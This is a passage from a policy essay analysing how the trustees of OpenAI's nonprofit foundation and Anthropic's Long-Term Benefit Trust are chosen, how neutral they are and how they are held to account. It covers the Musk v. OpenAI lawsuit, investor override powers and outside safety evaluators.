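| Independence | Met | Met toward investors, but not toward state politicians | Weak, because the owner controlled money and staff and eventually forced them out | Met for single decisions, though Meta influences future funding |
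| Disinterest | Mostly met; board members don't share in the profits | Mostly met, for the same reason | In doubt; the chair also ran a nonprofit that the company's foundation supported | Mostly met |
| Duty to weigh all affected claims | Not met; the company and the charter's causes come first | Not met; the duty was to the school | Not met; the duty was to the company, its mission and its brand | Partly met, but only for questions about content |
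| Competence with information | Met | Probably met | In doubt; they misjudged what they could achieve | Partly met; Meta supplies many of the facts |
| Enforceability | Partly met; a Danish authority supervises the foundation | Met, through the attorney general and the court | Weak; until 2025 only fellow independent directors could remove one | Partly met; the trustees can remove members for misconduct |

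None of these bodies had both firm control of a company and a duty to everyone the company affects. The Novo Nordisk Foundation comes closest to meeting the other four conditions, and it used its power to improve the business. The cases are therefore better evidence about whether trustees can keep power than about whether they would use it neutrally.

The companies also differ greatly from AI developers. The foundation-owned companies in Schröder and Thomsen's listed sample were 68 years old on average. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their own growth, which frontier AI developers can't do. Schröder and Thomsen also found that listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less on their assets than unlisted ones and invested less, and they suggest that pressure from outside shareholders may be responsible. OpenAI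 and Anthropic rely far more on investors and suppliers than most foundation-owned companies do.

No trustee in these cases had to judge a catastrophic risk. A mistake at Hershey might have closed a factory, and a mistake by the Oversight Board might leave a dangerous post online. Novo Nordisk's drugs can seriously injure people, but the company can't sell a new one until medicines regulators decide it is safe enough.

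## Whether the trustees are neutral

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors meet in private, so outsiders have to judge their neutrality from what they own, who chose them and what their missions require. Neutrality can mean having no stake in the outcome, giving every claim its due weight, or having no aims of one's own. Anthropic's trustees come fairly close to having no stake, but both groups have aims.

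### Why AI companies bring in outsiders

Startups normally leave control with their founders, their investors or both, because that helps them attract money and talent on good terms. According to Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave power to outsiders to protect company decisions from pressure to raise the value of the shares. Weiss calls these outsiders "Alignment Stewards". They are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to be committed to the public.

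Weiss doubts that putting outsiders without shares in charge works well. A company can neglect safety because its managers prefer profit, or because they honestly fail to see a danger. Replacing a manager who owns shares with an outsider helps with the first problem but may make the second worse, since the outsider usually knows less about the product than the people who built it. Outsiders also depend on whoever supplies the company's money, computing power and knowledge. Weiss argues that even a steward who wanted exactly what society wants might give in if the alternative were to watch the company fail. This roughly describes what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

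Weiss also worries that unusual structures could harm society by scaring off investors and slowing down useful inventions, though a few elite startups may be able to manage with them. Anthropic evidently could, since it sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public with its trust in place. Weiss concludes that regulators shouldn't treat such structures as a benchmark for the industry, and the record so far supports that. But disinterest still has some value, because taking away a director's shares removes one reason to make a bad decision, even if ignorance and dependence on suppliers remain.

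### Pay, shares and careers

Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, don't share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service, according to the company's announcement of Ben Bernanke as a trustee. The Trust doesn't gain from a rising share price either, because its present share carries no financial claim. Its original Class T shares carried a very small one, as Morley and colleagues noted in 2023.

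Careers are harder to regulate than shareholdings. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, he was planning to move to Stanford University that summer. In April the Trust chose the director who gave it a board majority, and in August Cuéllar left the Trust for an executive job at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he had the job in mind in April, but other trustees now know that such a move is possible, and any who hope for one have a reason not to annoy the people who could hire them. A rule that former trustees must wait a few years before working for Anthropic would remove most of the temptation.

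Bernanke's role raises a milder concern. Anthropic expects him to contribute to its economic research as well as serve as a trustee. He will probably learn more about the company from the research than from briefings. But he may also come to think of its staff as colleagues, and in the experiments that Blair and Stout relied on, people were kinder to members of their own group.

At OpenAI, the difficulty starts with directors who sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business. A charity can pay its directors reasonable fees but not a share of its surplus. That rule doesn't stop the business from paying them for serving on its own board, and companies commonly pay directors partly in stock. Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the business, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where profit and the mission might conflict.

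Even if a director who sits on both boards owned no stock, she would have to judge for the Foundation whether she and her colleagues at the business had given profit too much weight. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 illustrate the problem. David Vélez runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Robin Vince runs BNY, an American custody bank. Dina called their appointment the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that a stock market listing was coming. A charity that owns so much stock needs people who understand finance. But if OpenAI chose them partly to reassure future shareholders, then that aim also helped decide who sits on the charity's board.

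### A charity that owns one stock

Even if every director of the Foundation were personally disinterested, the Foundation would still have a large financial interest in OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with OpenAI equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it almost $17 billion, about 400 times what it gave away that year.

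In the earlier example of a model release, launching at once earned the shareholders an extra $600 million. The Foundation owns 26% of the business, so its share would be $156 million, nearly four times its grants in all of 2025. A director who owns no shares and isn't greedy might still reason that the money could pay for medical research and save lives. This temptation is more respectable than private gain, and harder to notice in oneself. The safety rule in the California memorandum is meant to keep shareholders' financial interests out of such decisions, but it can't stop a director from thinking about what the Foundation could do with the money.

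The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares in the business and spreading the money across many investments. In principle, it could keep control by holding on to its Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the business's directors. But a large stake in an unlisted company is difficult to sell, and a big sale might alarm other investors. The Foundation would also miss any later growth in the shares it sold. Hershey's trustees wanted to diversify for similar reasons in 2002, although they would have given up control as well.

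### Who chooses the trustees?

Whether a trustee gives due weight to the interests of workers or strangers depends little on whether she has a stake herself. It depends more on what she knows and whom she listens to, and therefore on who chose her.

Kevin Frazier, the law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing Anthropic's first trustees might help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Only one of those trustees remains, so the founders' direct influence has faded. According to Zinner, the trustees now choose new members by majority vote and can renew one another's terms indefinitely.

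The company still takes part in choosing trustees. The trustees must give advance notice of an appointment to the board committee on which Daniela Amodei sits. Notice is much weaker than a veto, but when Richard Fontaine joined the Trust, Anthropic's announcement quoted him on his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" (the chief executive, the president and the Trust). It's sensible for a candidate to meet the people he will oversee. However, the announcement mentioned consultation with Anthropic but not with any union, consumer group or public body.

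The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors. OpenAI's management has little need for a right to be consulted, because Sam Altman was on the Foundation's board when the restructuring closed.

### From AI safety to national security and economics

Nine people have served as Anthropic trustees.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | Since 2023 |
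| Jason Matheny | Ran RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher on AI safety | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Ran Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Ran effective altruism organizations | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since June 2025 |
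| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's supreme court | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and government science adviser | Since October 2026 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. It has supplied much of the money and many of the people for research on AI safety. In 2023 the Trust drew heavily on both the movement and AI safety research. Christiano worked on AI safety, Robinson led organizations in the movement, and Shah and Bahl ran charities of the kind the movement tends to support.

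The four trustees in late 2026 come from global health, national security, economics and physics. None has made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists it first among the fields in which the trustees are meant to have expertise. Stubbs probably comes closest, having written about how to keep scientific research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question.

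The first trustees shared many assumptions, and a critic of effective altruism could reasonably have called the Trust partisan. The present trustees have less in common, and Bernanke knows far more than his predecessors did about how a shock spreads through an economy. But the present group is probably less able than the first to challenge a technical claim about a dangerous model.

The trustees' backgrounds have also had less effect on the company's board than one might expect. All four directors the Trust has appointed so far were business executives, and it chose two of them while Bahl and Robinson were still trustees. One of the four, Chris Liddell, had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, as Anthropic noted when he joined. These directors would vote on whether to hold back a model, and the trustees' concern for the public can influence that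 vote only through them.

For OpenAI, the table lists the nonprofit's board at the restructuring in October 2025 and three people who joined in 2026.

| Director | Background | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | 2018 |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Software executive, formerly at Salesforce | November 2023 |
| Larry Summers | Economist and former Treasury secretary | November 2023; resigned November 2025 |
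| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Returned March 2024 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician and former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | March 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general and former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 |
| Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon | August 2024 |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | January 2025 |
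| David Vélez | Founder and head of Nubank | July 2026 |
| Robin Vince | Head of BNY | July 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Researcher on AI safety | September 2026 |

Seven of the twelve made their careers mainly in business or finance. The only two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano, are the two who have no vote on the board of the business. They sit on the safety committee, where their knowledge is most useful, but no one with their training votes when the business's directors decide how much to spend on research or which customers to accept.

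Christiano, the only person who has served on both bodies, left the Trust in 2024 to work for the US government. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) shows how some people saw his later appointment at OpenAI. In a footnote to his statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective guesses. Someone with views that definite isn't neutral in the sense of having no aims. But he stated his views before taking the job, so others can compare them with whatever committee decisions become public.

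### People with nobody in the room

No trustee or Foundation director in the tables came from a trade union or a consumer organization, and none has had a job representing users. Anthropic's employees have some votes through their Class E shares, but the people most likely to lose work to AI are employed elsewhere. On the Trust, Bernanke comes closest to representing them, because he has studied unemployment as an economist.

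People outside the United States have some representation through Shah, whose charity works in poorer countries, and Vélez, who built his bank in Latin America. But all four of Anthropic's trustees in late 2026 have spent much of their careers in American institutions, and two of them, Fontaine and Stubbs, have worked on American national security. If the US government asked for a version of a model that helped it spy on foreigners, those two might understand the request better than the other trustees. They might also more readily count the benefits to Americans than the harm to the people under surveillance.

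A defender could answer that a neutral body shouldn't have delegates. Judges aren't chosen from the litigants' families, and a board with a seat for every interest might only bargain. Representation can work, as it does in large German companies, where employees elect up to half of the supervisory board, but those members openly speak for the employees.

A judge doesn't have to represent either side to be neutral, because both sides have a right to be heard. Anthropic can put its case to the trustees whenever it likes, but a translator in Manila whose work is disappearing has no similar right, and the trustees will learn about her only if they think to ask. Regular hearings for affected groups, or paid staff who gather evidence from them, would let the trustees weigh these groups' interests without becoming their delegates.

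### Missions that assume the company should build AI

The OpenAI Foundation exists to "ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's charter names the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" as its public benefit. Both purposes presuppose that somebody will build the technology, and Anthropic's treats building it responsibly as the benefit itself.

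OpenAI's wording leaves directors slightly more room to stop. A Foundation director who became convinced that humanity would be better off if OpenAI stopped could argue that stopping served the mission, because under OpenAI's founding charter, helping others to reach the goal would also count. An Anthropic director could defend a long delay as responsible development, but would have trouble defending a permanent end to the work, because that would abandon the purpose in the company's charter.

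Neither body is likely to reopen the question of whether to build advanced AI. Someone who thinks no company should build it would rarely accept a seat, and the current members would rarely offer them one. Christiano is about as pessimistic about the risk as any director could be, and he joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it. The businesses also depend on developing AI further. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, on the assumption that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals.

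Anthropic's founders have a serious argument for building frontier AI. If powerful AI is coming anyway, they say, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Whether that's right depends largely on how much each additional developer speeds up the rest, which nobody has measured well. A trustee who is loyal to the mission already assumes it is right. So the trustees could be neutral about when to release a model or how to test it, but not about whether the company should be making it. Berle and Means never faced this difficulty, because hardly anyone in 1932 wanted the railroads and steel companies to stop operating, so their technocrats only had to decide how to divide the proceeds.

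A good reply to the complaint about missions is that a stated purpose leaves a trustee fewer excuses than an open-ended duty to balance every claim, the kind of duty that worried Berle in Dodd's proposal. A trustee who must advance a published mission can't use the company to promote her favorite political cause, and outsiders can judge her decisions against that mission.

The reply works better for narrow missions than for Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Hershey's trustees had to support a school, and anyone could see whether the money arrived. Anthropic's mission could justify either releasing a model or holding it back. It constrains its trustees heavily on whether to build AI, a question on which a neutral person would want to keep an open mind, but gives them little guidance on how to build it, where guidance would be useful. OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety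 questions is stricter, because it at least excludes other considerations.

### Dividing the income

The main task of Berle and Means's neutral controllers was to divide the corporations' income. Both AI companies have set aside large sums for the public, though in very different ways.

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million of that. Its priorities include curing diseases and reducing the dangers of AI. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of its wealth at the end of 2025. Because it doesn't count as a private foundation, it is exempt from the American rule that private foundations spend roughly 5% of their investments each year, which here would come to more than $8 billion. However,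 it acquired most of this wealth only in October 2025 and can't easily turn it into cash. OpenAI said then that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment, and the grants approved in those eight months equal about 4% of that.

Anthropic announced its own scheme in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), eight days before it filed its prospectus. It put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which may donate large sums to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the previous threshold. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the prospectus, explains that the price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of 120 trading days. The first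 threshold would be $124.50.

Anthropic wholly owns the Fund, which is a company, and the board decides where the money goes until it approves another arrangement. Anthropic says it chose a company over a charity for flexibility, and it has ruled out spending the shares on lobbying or politics. But it hasn't yet given the shares to anyone, because its own subsidiary holds them, whereas a charity's assets are locked into charitable use. Until the Fund starts paying out, Anthropic has made a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, which gives some assurance but much less than a gift would.

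The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are larger than the Fund, at about 1.3 billion shares, worth about $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, and about half of employees take part. Token Runner quotes Anthropic's estimate that the Fund, the pledges and the matching will together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The company gives no breakdown, but these figures imply about 8% from the founders and 7% from the employees and the match.

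| Money for the public | Approximate size | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The Foundation's directors, most of whom also direct the business |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the shares, or $70 billion | Anthropic's board, for now |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 8% of the shares, or $112 billion | Each founder |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | 7% of the shares, or about $100 billion | Mainly the employees who give |

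Greed doesn't explain these enormous sums well. The founders could have kept their shares, and Anthropic points out that other technology companies give their executives ever larger stock awards as the business grows. By Friedman's standard, the founders' gifts are the easiest to defend because the founders are giving away their own property. The Fund also spends other shareholders' money, though people who bought shares in the public offering could read about it before buying.

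Berle and Means, however, wanted controllers to set wages, prices and dividends by public policy, whereas most of this money goes to charity after the business has earned whatever it can. (Anthropic's discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions are a small exception.) None of the people in the last column of the table takes instructions from the public. The share of its stock that Anthropic has promised to the public good is close to the 21% federal tax rate on corporate profits, but voters can replace the members of Congress who decide how to spend the tax. Anthropic's trustees at least choose most of the directors who control the Fund, so they could press for an outside body to help decide who receives its money. They have no say over the much larger sums that the founders and employees will give away.

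## Who can hold the trustees to account

In his 1932 reply to Dodd, Berle said that lawyers should keep insisting on managers' duty to shareholders until somebody offered an enforceable scheme of responsibilities "to someone else". At OpenAI and Anthropic, that "someone else" is humanity, which can't hire a lawyer or vote out a director. If the trustees neglect humanity's interests, they can be held to account only if someone notices, has a legal right to act and is willing to use it.

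### State attorneys general

A charity's directors answer mainly to the state attorney general, who can take them to court for misusing the charity's assets or abandoning its purpose. Until 1964 nobody else in California could do so, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. California's attorney general can also ask a court to remove a director. In a brief in the same case, OpenAI (2026) argued that the only others with this right under state law are a fellow director and a large enough group of the nonprofit's members. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI's directors are also its members, so if the brief is right, the attorney general is the only person outside the board who can ask for a director's removal.

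The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the most power over OpenAI before its restructuring in October 2025, because the company needed them not to object. They could hold up the deal without proving wrongdoing. Now they would have to discover a breach and prove it in court. The notices and meetings OpenAI promised California will help detect a breach, but proving one is difficult when the purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity. An attorney general could probably stop the Foundation from giving up its control shares or abolishing its safety committee. Showing that the committee should have delayed a particular model would be much harder.

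Fried and Reiter doubt that the two attorney general offices have the will, the means or the political clout to protect the public interest effectively. They cite the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who has pointed out that attorneys general are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits well.

Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, which partly meets Friedman's demand that a political process choose people who exercise public power. But only about 12% of Americans live in those states, and people elsewhere have no vote. Both states also have reasons to keep companies happy, since California wants AI jobs and Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there and can leave, as The Trade Desk did. When Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the sale of Hershey, the people at risk were voters in his own state who knew about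 the danger, but there is no similar group of voters for a small chance of a worldwide disaster.

A California attorney general who doesn't want to sue can let a private person, called a relator, sue in the attorney general's name. Musk applied for this permission with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who worked for him. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) reports that the attorney general turned them down in April 2025. Delaware's attorney general filed a friend-of-the-court brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, but neither state took over the case, so Musk had to rely on his own rights as a donor.

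### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for its office rent. The U.S. District Court order bases its account largely on the founders' messages. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, Musk wrote that he would stop giving unless the others committed themselves to the nonprofit. Sam Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, gave similar assurances, but in November he wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary a year later, then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it.

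Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, two months after dropping a similar suit in state court. He began with 26 claims. By April 2026 he was pursuing four against OpenAI and its leaders, and he dropped the two fraud claims shortly before the trial.

| Claim | What Musk had to show, in outline |
|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | He gave money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and OpenAI broke them |
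| Fraud | OpenAI's leaders promised to keep the nonprofit structure without meaning it |
| Constructive fraud | They misled someone who was legally entitled to rely on them, whether or not they intended to |
| Unjust enrichment | They kept a benefit from his money that they ought in fairness to give up |

He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI to breach the trust.

For most of the case, Musk and OpenAI disputed whether a donor may sue, which depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question "a toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring while the case continued (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). But she offered an early trial because she thought an unlawful conversion could harm the public.

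In January 2026 she ruled that Musk could take his claims to trial. She relied on the 1964 decision in which California's highest court ended the attorney general's monopoly by allowing people with a special interest in a charity to sue. She also cited a 2005 case in which a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and lung surgery at UCLA was allowed to sue when the university failed to fill it properly. She rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost any such right by giving through intermediaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that the parties were still disputing on April 30, during the trial, whether OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's gifts, which he said would give him a right to sue under a California statute.

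Musk changed his demands shortly before the trial. In January he had asked for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion, over 2,600 times what he had given and more than half of what the Foundation owned at the end of 2025. In April he asked instead for the money to go back to the charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the 2025 restructuring and supervise OpenAI's future product releases.

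OpenAI objected that a claim on the charity's behalf belongs to the charity, and that the judge had already dismissed Musk's claims of that kind. If OpenAI was right, a donor could sue a charity to get money for himself but not to get money returned to the charity, a rule poorly suited to protecting the public.

The trial ended on May 18, 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a jury of nine took two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. No one decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI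 loss* (2026) reports that the verdict form covered only the deadline, and that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Any appeal will probably focus on a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person should have realized that OpenAI had changed, according to University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

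Deadlines like this are a particular problem when a charity changes gradually. Musk's suit, filed in August 2024, had to rest mainly on things he could not have learned before August 2021. But OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that the company was "essentially captured by Microsoft". If a donor sues at the first step, a court may find that nothing serious has happened yet, but the deadline may pass before the whole pattern is clear.

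Few people could bring another lawsuit like Musk's. OpenAI now raises its money from investors and customers, so it has little need for new donors, and its early donors face much the same time limits for suing as Musk. Anthropic has always been a business that sells shares, and it has no founding donors.

Musk was also an awkward guardian for a charity, since he controls a rival AI company. According to Local News Matters, the judge kept his motives separate from the question of whether OpenAI was following its charitable purpose. That seems right, because a competitor may be the only private person with enough money and patience to bring such a case. Musk got no remedy, but his suit made public information about how OpenAI's trustees behave that no regulator had published, including Brockman's notes and Zico Kolter's testimony that the safety committee had twice asked for delays.

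### Who can enforce Anthropic's Trust?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust isn't a charity, so no attorney general supervises it as one. Its founding document can name someone to enforce the trust, and if it names nobody, Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the Trust, wrote in 2023 that its agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. They didn't specify the amount or the period. Bilanz reported in late October 2026 that the Trust's terms were still undisclosed.

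The right to enforce the Trust lets a stockholder ask a court to make the trustees follow its terms, whereas the stockholders' power to override the Trust lets them change those terms. Enforcement is a normal feature of trust law and gives investors no general power over the trustees' choices. Fried and Reiter consider it much less important than the override power.

The vacancy Jay Kreps left on Anthropic's board in May 2026 shows how little the right to sue the trustees may achieve. For more than four months, the trustees didn't use their power to choose a majority of the board. Even if that had breached their duty, which would depend on the agreement's wording, it's hard to see who would have sued. Anthropic could have, but the vacancy gave the founders more influence over its board. Large stockholders had no financial reason to want another director who might vote against a profitable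 release. When trustees do too little for the public, the people harmed have no right to sue, and those who could sue may benefit.

Anthropic could fix much of this by naming an enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a retired judge, and giving that person the right to read the trustees' minutes and a budget for lawyers. It could also publish the agreement, which would cost even less.

Members of the public cannot themselves sue the trustees of either company. The directors of a public benefit corporation owe them no duty, and donors or stockholders can sue only because they have put in money. Someone injured by an AI system can claim damages from the developer, as Hugging Face could for the attack on its servers, but it couldn't ask a court to decide whether OpenAI's safety committee had been attentive. In 1964, California's court supported this restriction because it wanted to protect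 charities from harassing lawsuits. If anyone could sue on humanity's behalf, competitors and campaigners would challenge almost every release.

### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of OpenAI's and Anthropic's trustees expect them to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but focus more on the opposite one. They note that both companies take money from people who want a profit, then let trustees decide how much of that profit to give up. They call the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians" because, after the first group, existing trustees choose new ones.

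An ordinary company can pay its directors in stock so that they gain when they do the job well, but nobody can pay a guardian according to how much humanity has benefited, because nobody can measure that. Investors also can't replace a guardian who does badly. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals". They use the term "double trouble" for the risk that these guardians might hurt investors and also defeat their own mission.

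Their two examples are the Ben & Jerry's dispute, which ended with the licensee holding permanent rights to make the sales the directors had opposed, and OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. After the dismissal, an executive told the directors that letting the company die couldn't be their duty. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". Altman was reinstated, and some of the more cautious researchers later left.

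Fried and Reiter think this explains why Anthropic gave a supermajority of its stockholders the power to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. They call that power a "kill switch" and predict that few companies will choose guardians without one. They don't say that guardians always fail, and they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI having guardians whom investors can't remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies do much good, since competitors will take up any profitable work those companies abandon.

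The argument is strongest on accountability. A sincere trustee who owns no shares can still do something foolish, and Berle would have recognized the objection to leaving such a person accountable to no one.

It is weaker on what went wrong in the two cases. The directors at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI failed because others could undo their decisions. An owner controlled the money at Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's employees could leave. Someone could just as well conclude that guardians need more power, or better judgment about how much they have. The danger to OpenAI's investors passed, and the company was soon worth far more than a year earlier.

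An override would have changed the events of 2023 mainly by making the dismissal less likely. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have tried to dismiss Altman. Whether that would have made OpenAI safer depends on how dangerous one thinks it was to leave him in charge, and their theory can't settle that.

### Investors with an override

The opposite worry is that an override gives control back to the people the trustees are supposed to check. Even if investors never use it, trustees who know that a large enough group can remove them may avoid any decision that would annoy that group. Fried and Reiter expect this deterrent to work, but admit that it makes guardians more likely to do too little.

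Their defense is that investors are unlikely to use the override when humanity is really in danger, because most would not object to caution and the rest would fear public criticism or government action. They think investors would use it against trustees whom most people consider unreasonable.

The earlier example of a model release, with $600 million for shareholders and a 1 in 500 chance of a $500 billion disaster, gives this some support. Suppose the company were worth $1.4 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offering price, and the disaster would wipe it out. The shareholders' expected loss would be $1.4 trillion divided by 500, or $2.8 billion. That is more than the $600 million, so even shareholders who care only about money would want to wait.

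But shareholders lose only what the disaster does to their shares. If it cut the company's value by a fraction *d*, they would prefer to release the model whenever

*d* × $1.4 trillion / 500 < $600 million

which is true for any *d* below about 21%. A company that lost a tenth of its value after a $500 billion disaster would have shareholders who had been right, by their own lights, to take the chance. So selfish investors can be trusted with dangers that would also ruin the company. They can't be trusted with harm that mostly falls on other people, which is why the trustees are there.

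The defense also assumes that people can tell when the danger is real, but disputes about releasing a model are usually about whether it is. If the trustees delay a model and nothing bad happens, an investor can call the delay unreasonable, and the trustees can't prove that it prevented any harm.

Anthropic's public offering changed part of this debate by giving the founders new voting power. When Fried and Reiter published in May 2026, each founder owned slightly less than 2% of the company and outside investors held most of the rest. Fried and Reiter thought the founders might block the override if they were willing to give up some profit. If the override survives and counts general votes, outside investors can no longer use it without the founders, so it offers little protection against reckless trustees. The opposite worry changes too, because the people best placed to remove the trustees'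 powers now include the chief executive and the president, whose plans the trustees' directors are meant to question.

Fried and Reiter found a clause in Anthropic's charter that allowed a private agreement with investors to require the consent of 61% of the directors, or of the investors' own director, for certain decisions. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the Trust's right to choose a majority may not have been enough for the largest decisions. The clause may have lapsed when Anthropic went public.

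The power to override the trustees would be better placed with someone who neither profits from a model's release nor reports to the people who want it. For example, a court could remove a trustee for neglect or self-dealing if an independent enforcer applied to it. That would address Fried and Reiter's complaint that guardians answer to nobody, without letting investors punish a delay because it cost them money.

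### Examiners, auditors and regulators

Berle and Means expected the community to state its demands, and Bratton and Wachter think they meant an elected government to speak for it. Several outside bodies began to watch frontier developers more closely in 2026, but few of them can give the developers orders.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. That November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,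 though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its behavior, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has no legal authority over it. But its staff can look at the work every day without depending on managers to select the facts, which no trustee has been able to do. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs that may never have reached the safety committee. An evaluator in the building might have noticed them. This access would help the trustees and the committee most if evaluators reported to them directly, before any redaction.

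The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the developers signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, adds auditors to the checks on these companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what those controls must include. The accord is voluntary, and although a president has many informal ways to punish a company that breaks its word, he can choose not to use them.

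California has gone further by statute. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which matters because companies make some dangerous decisions long before releasing a model. The developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise safety concerns and pass those concerns on to their officers and directors at least every quarter. At Anthropic, those concerns would reach the directors whom its Trust appoints, but not the trustees.

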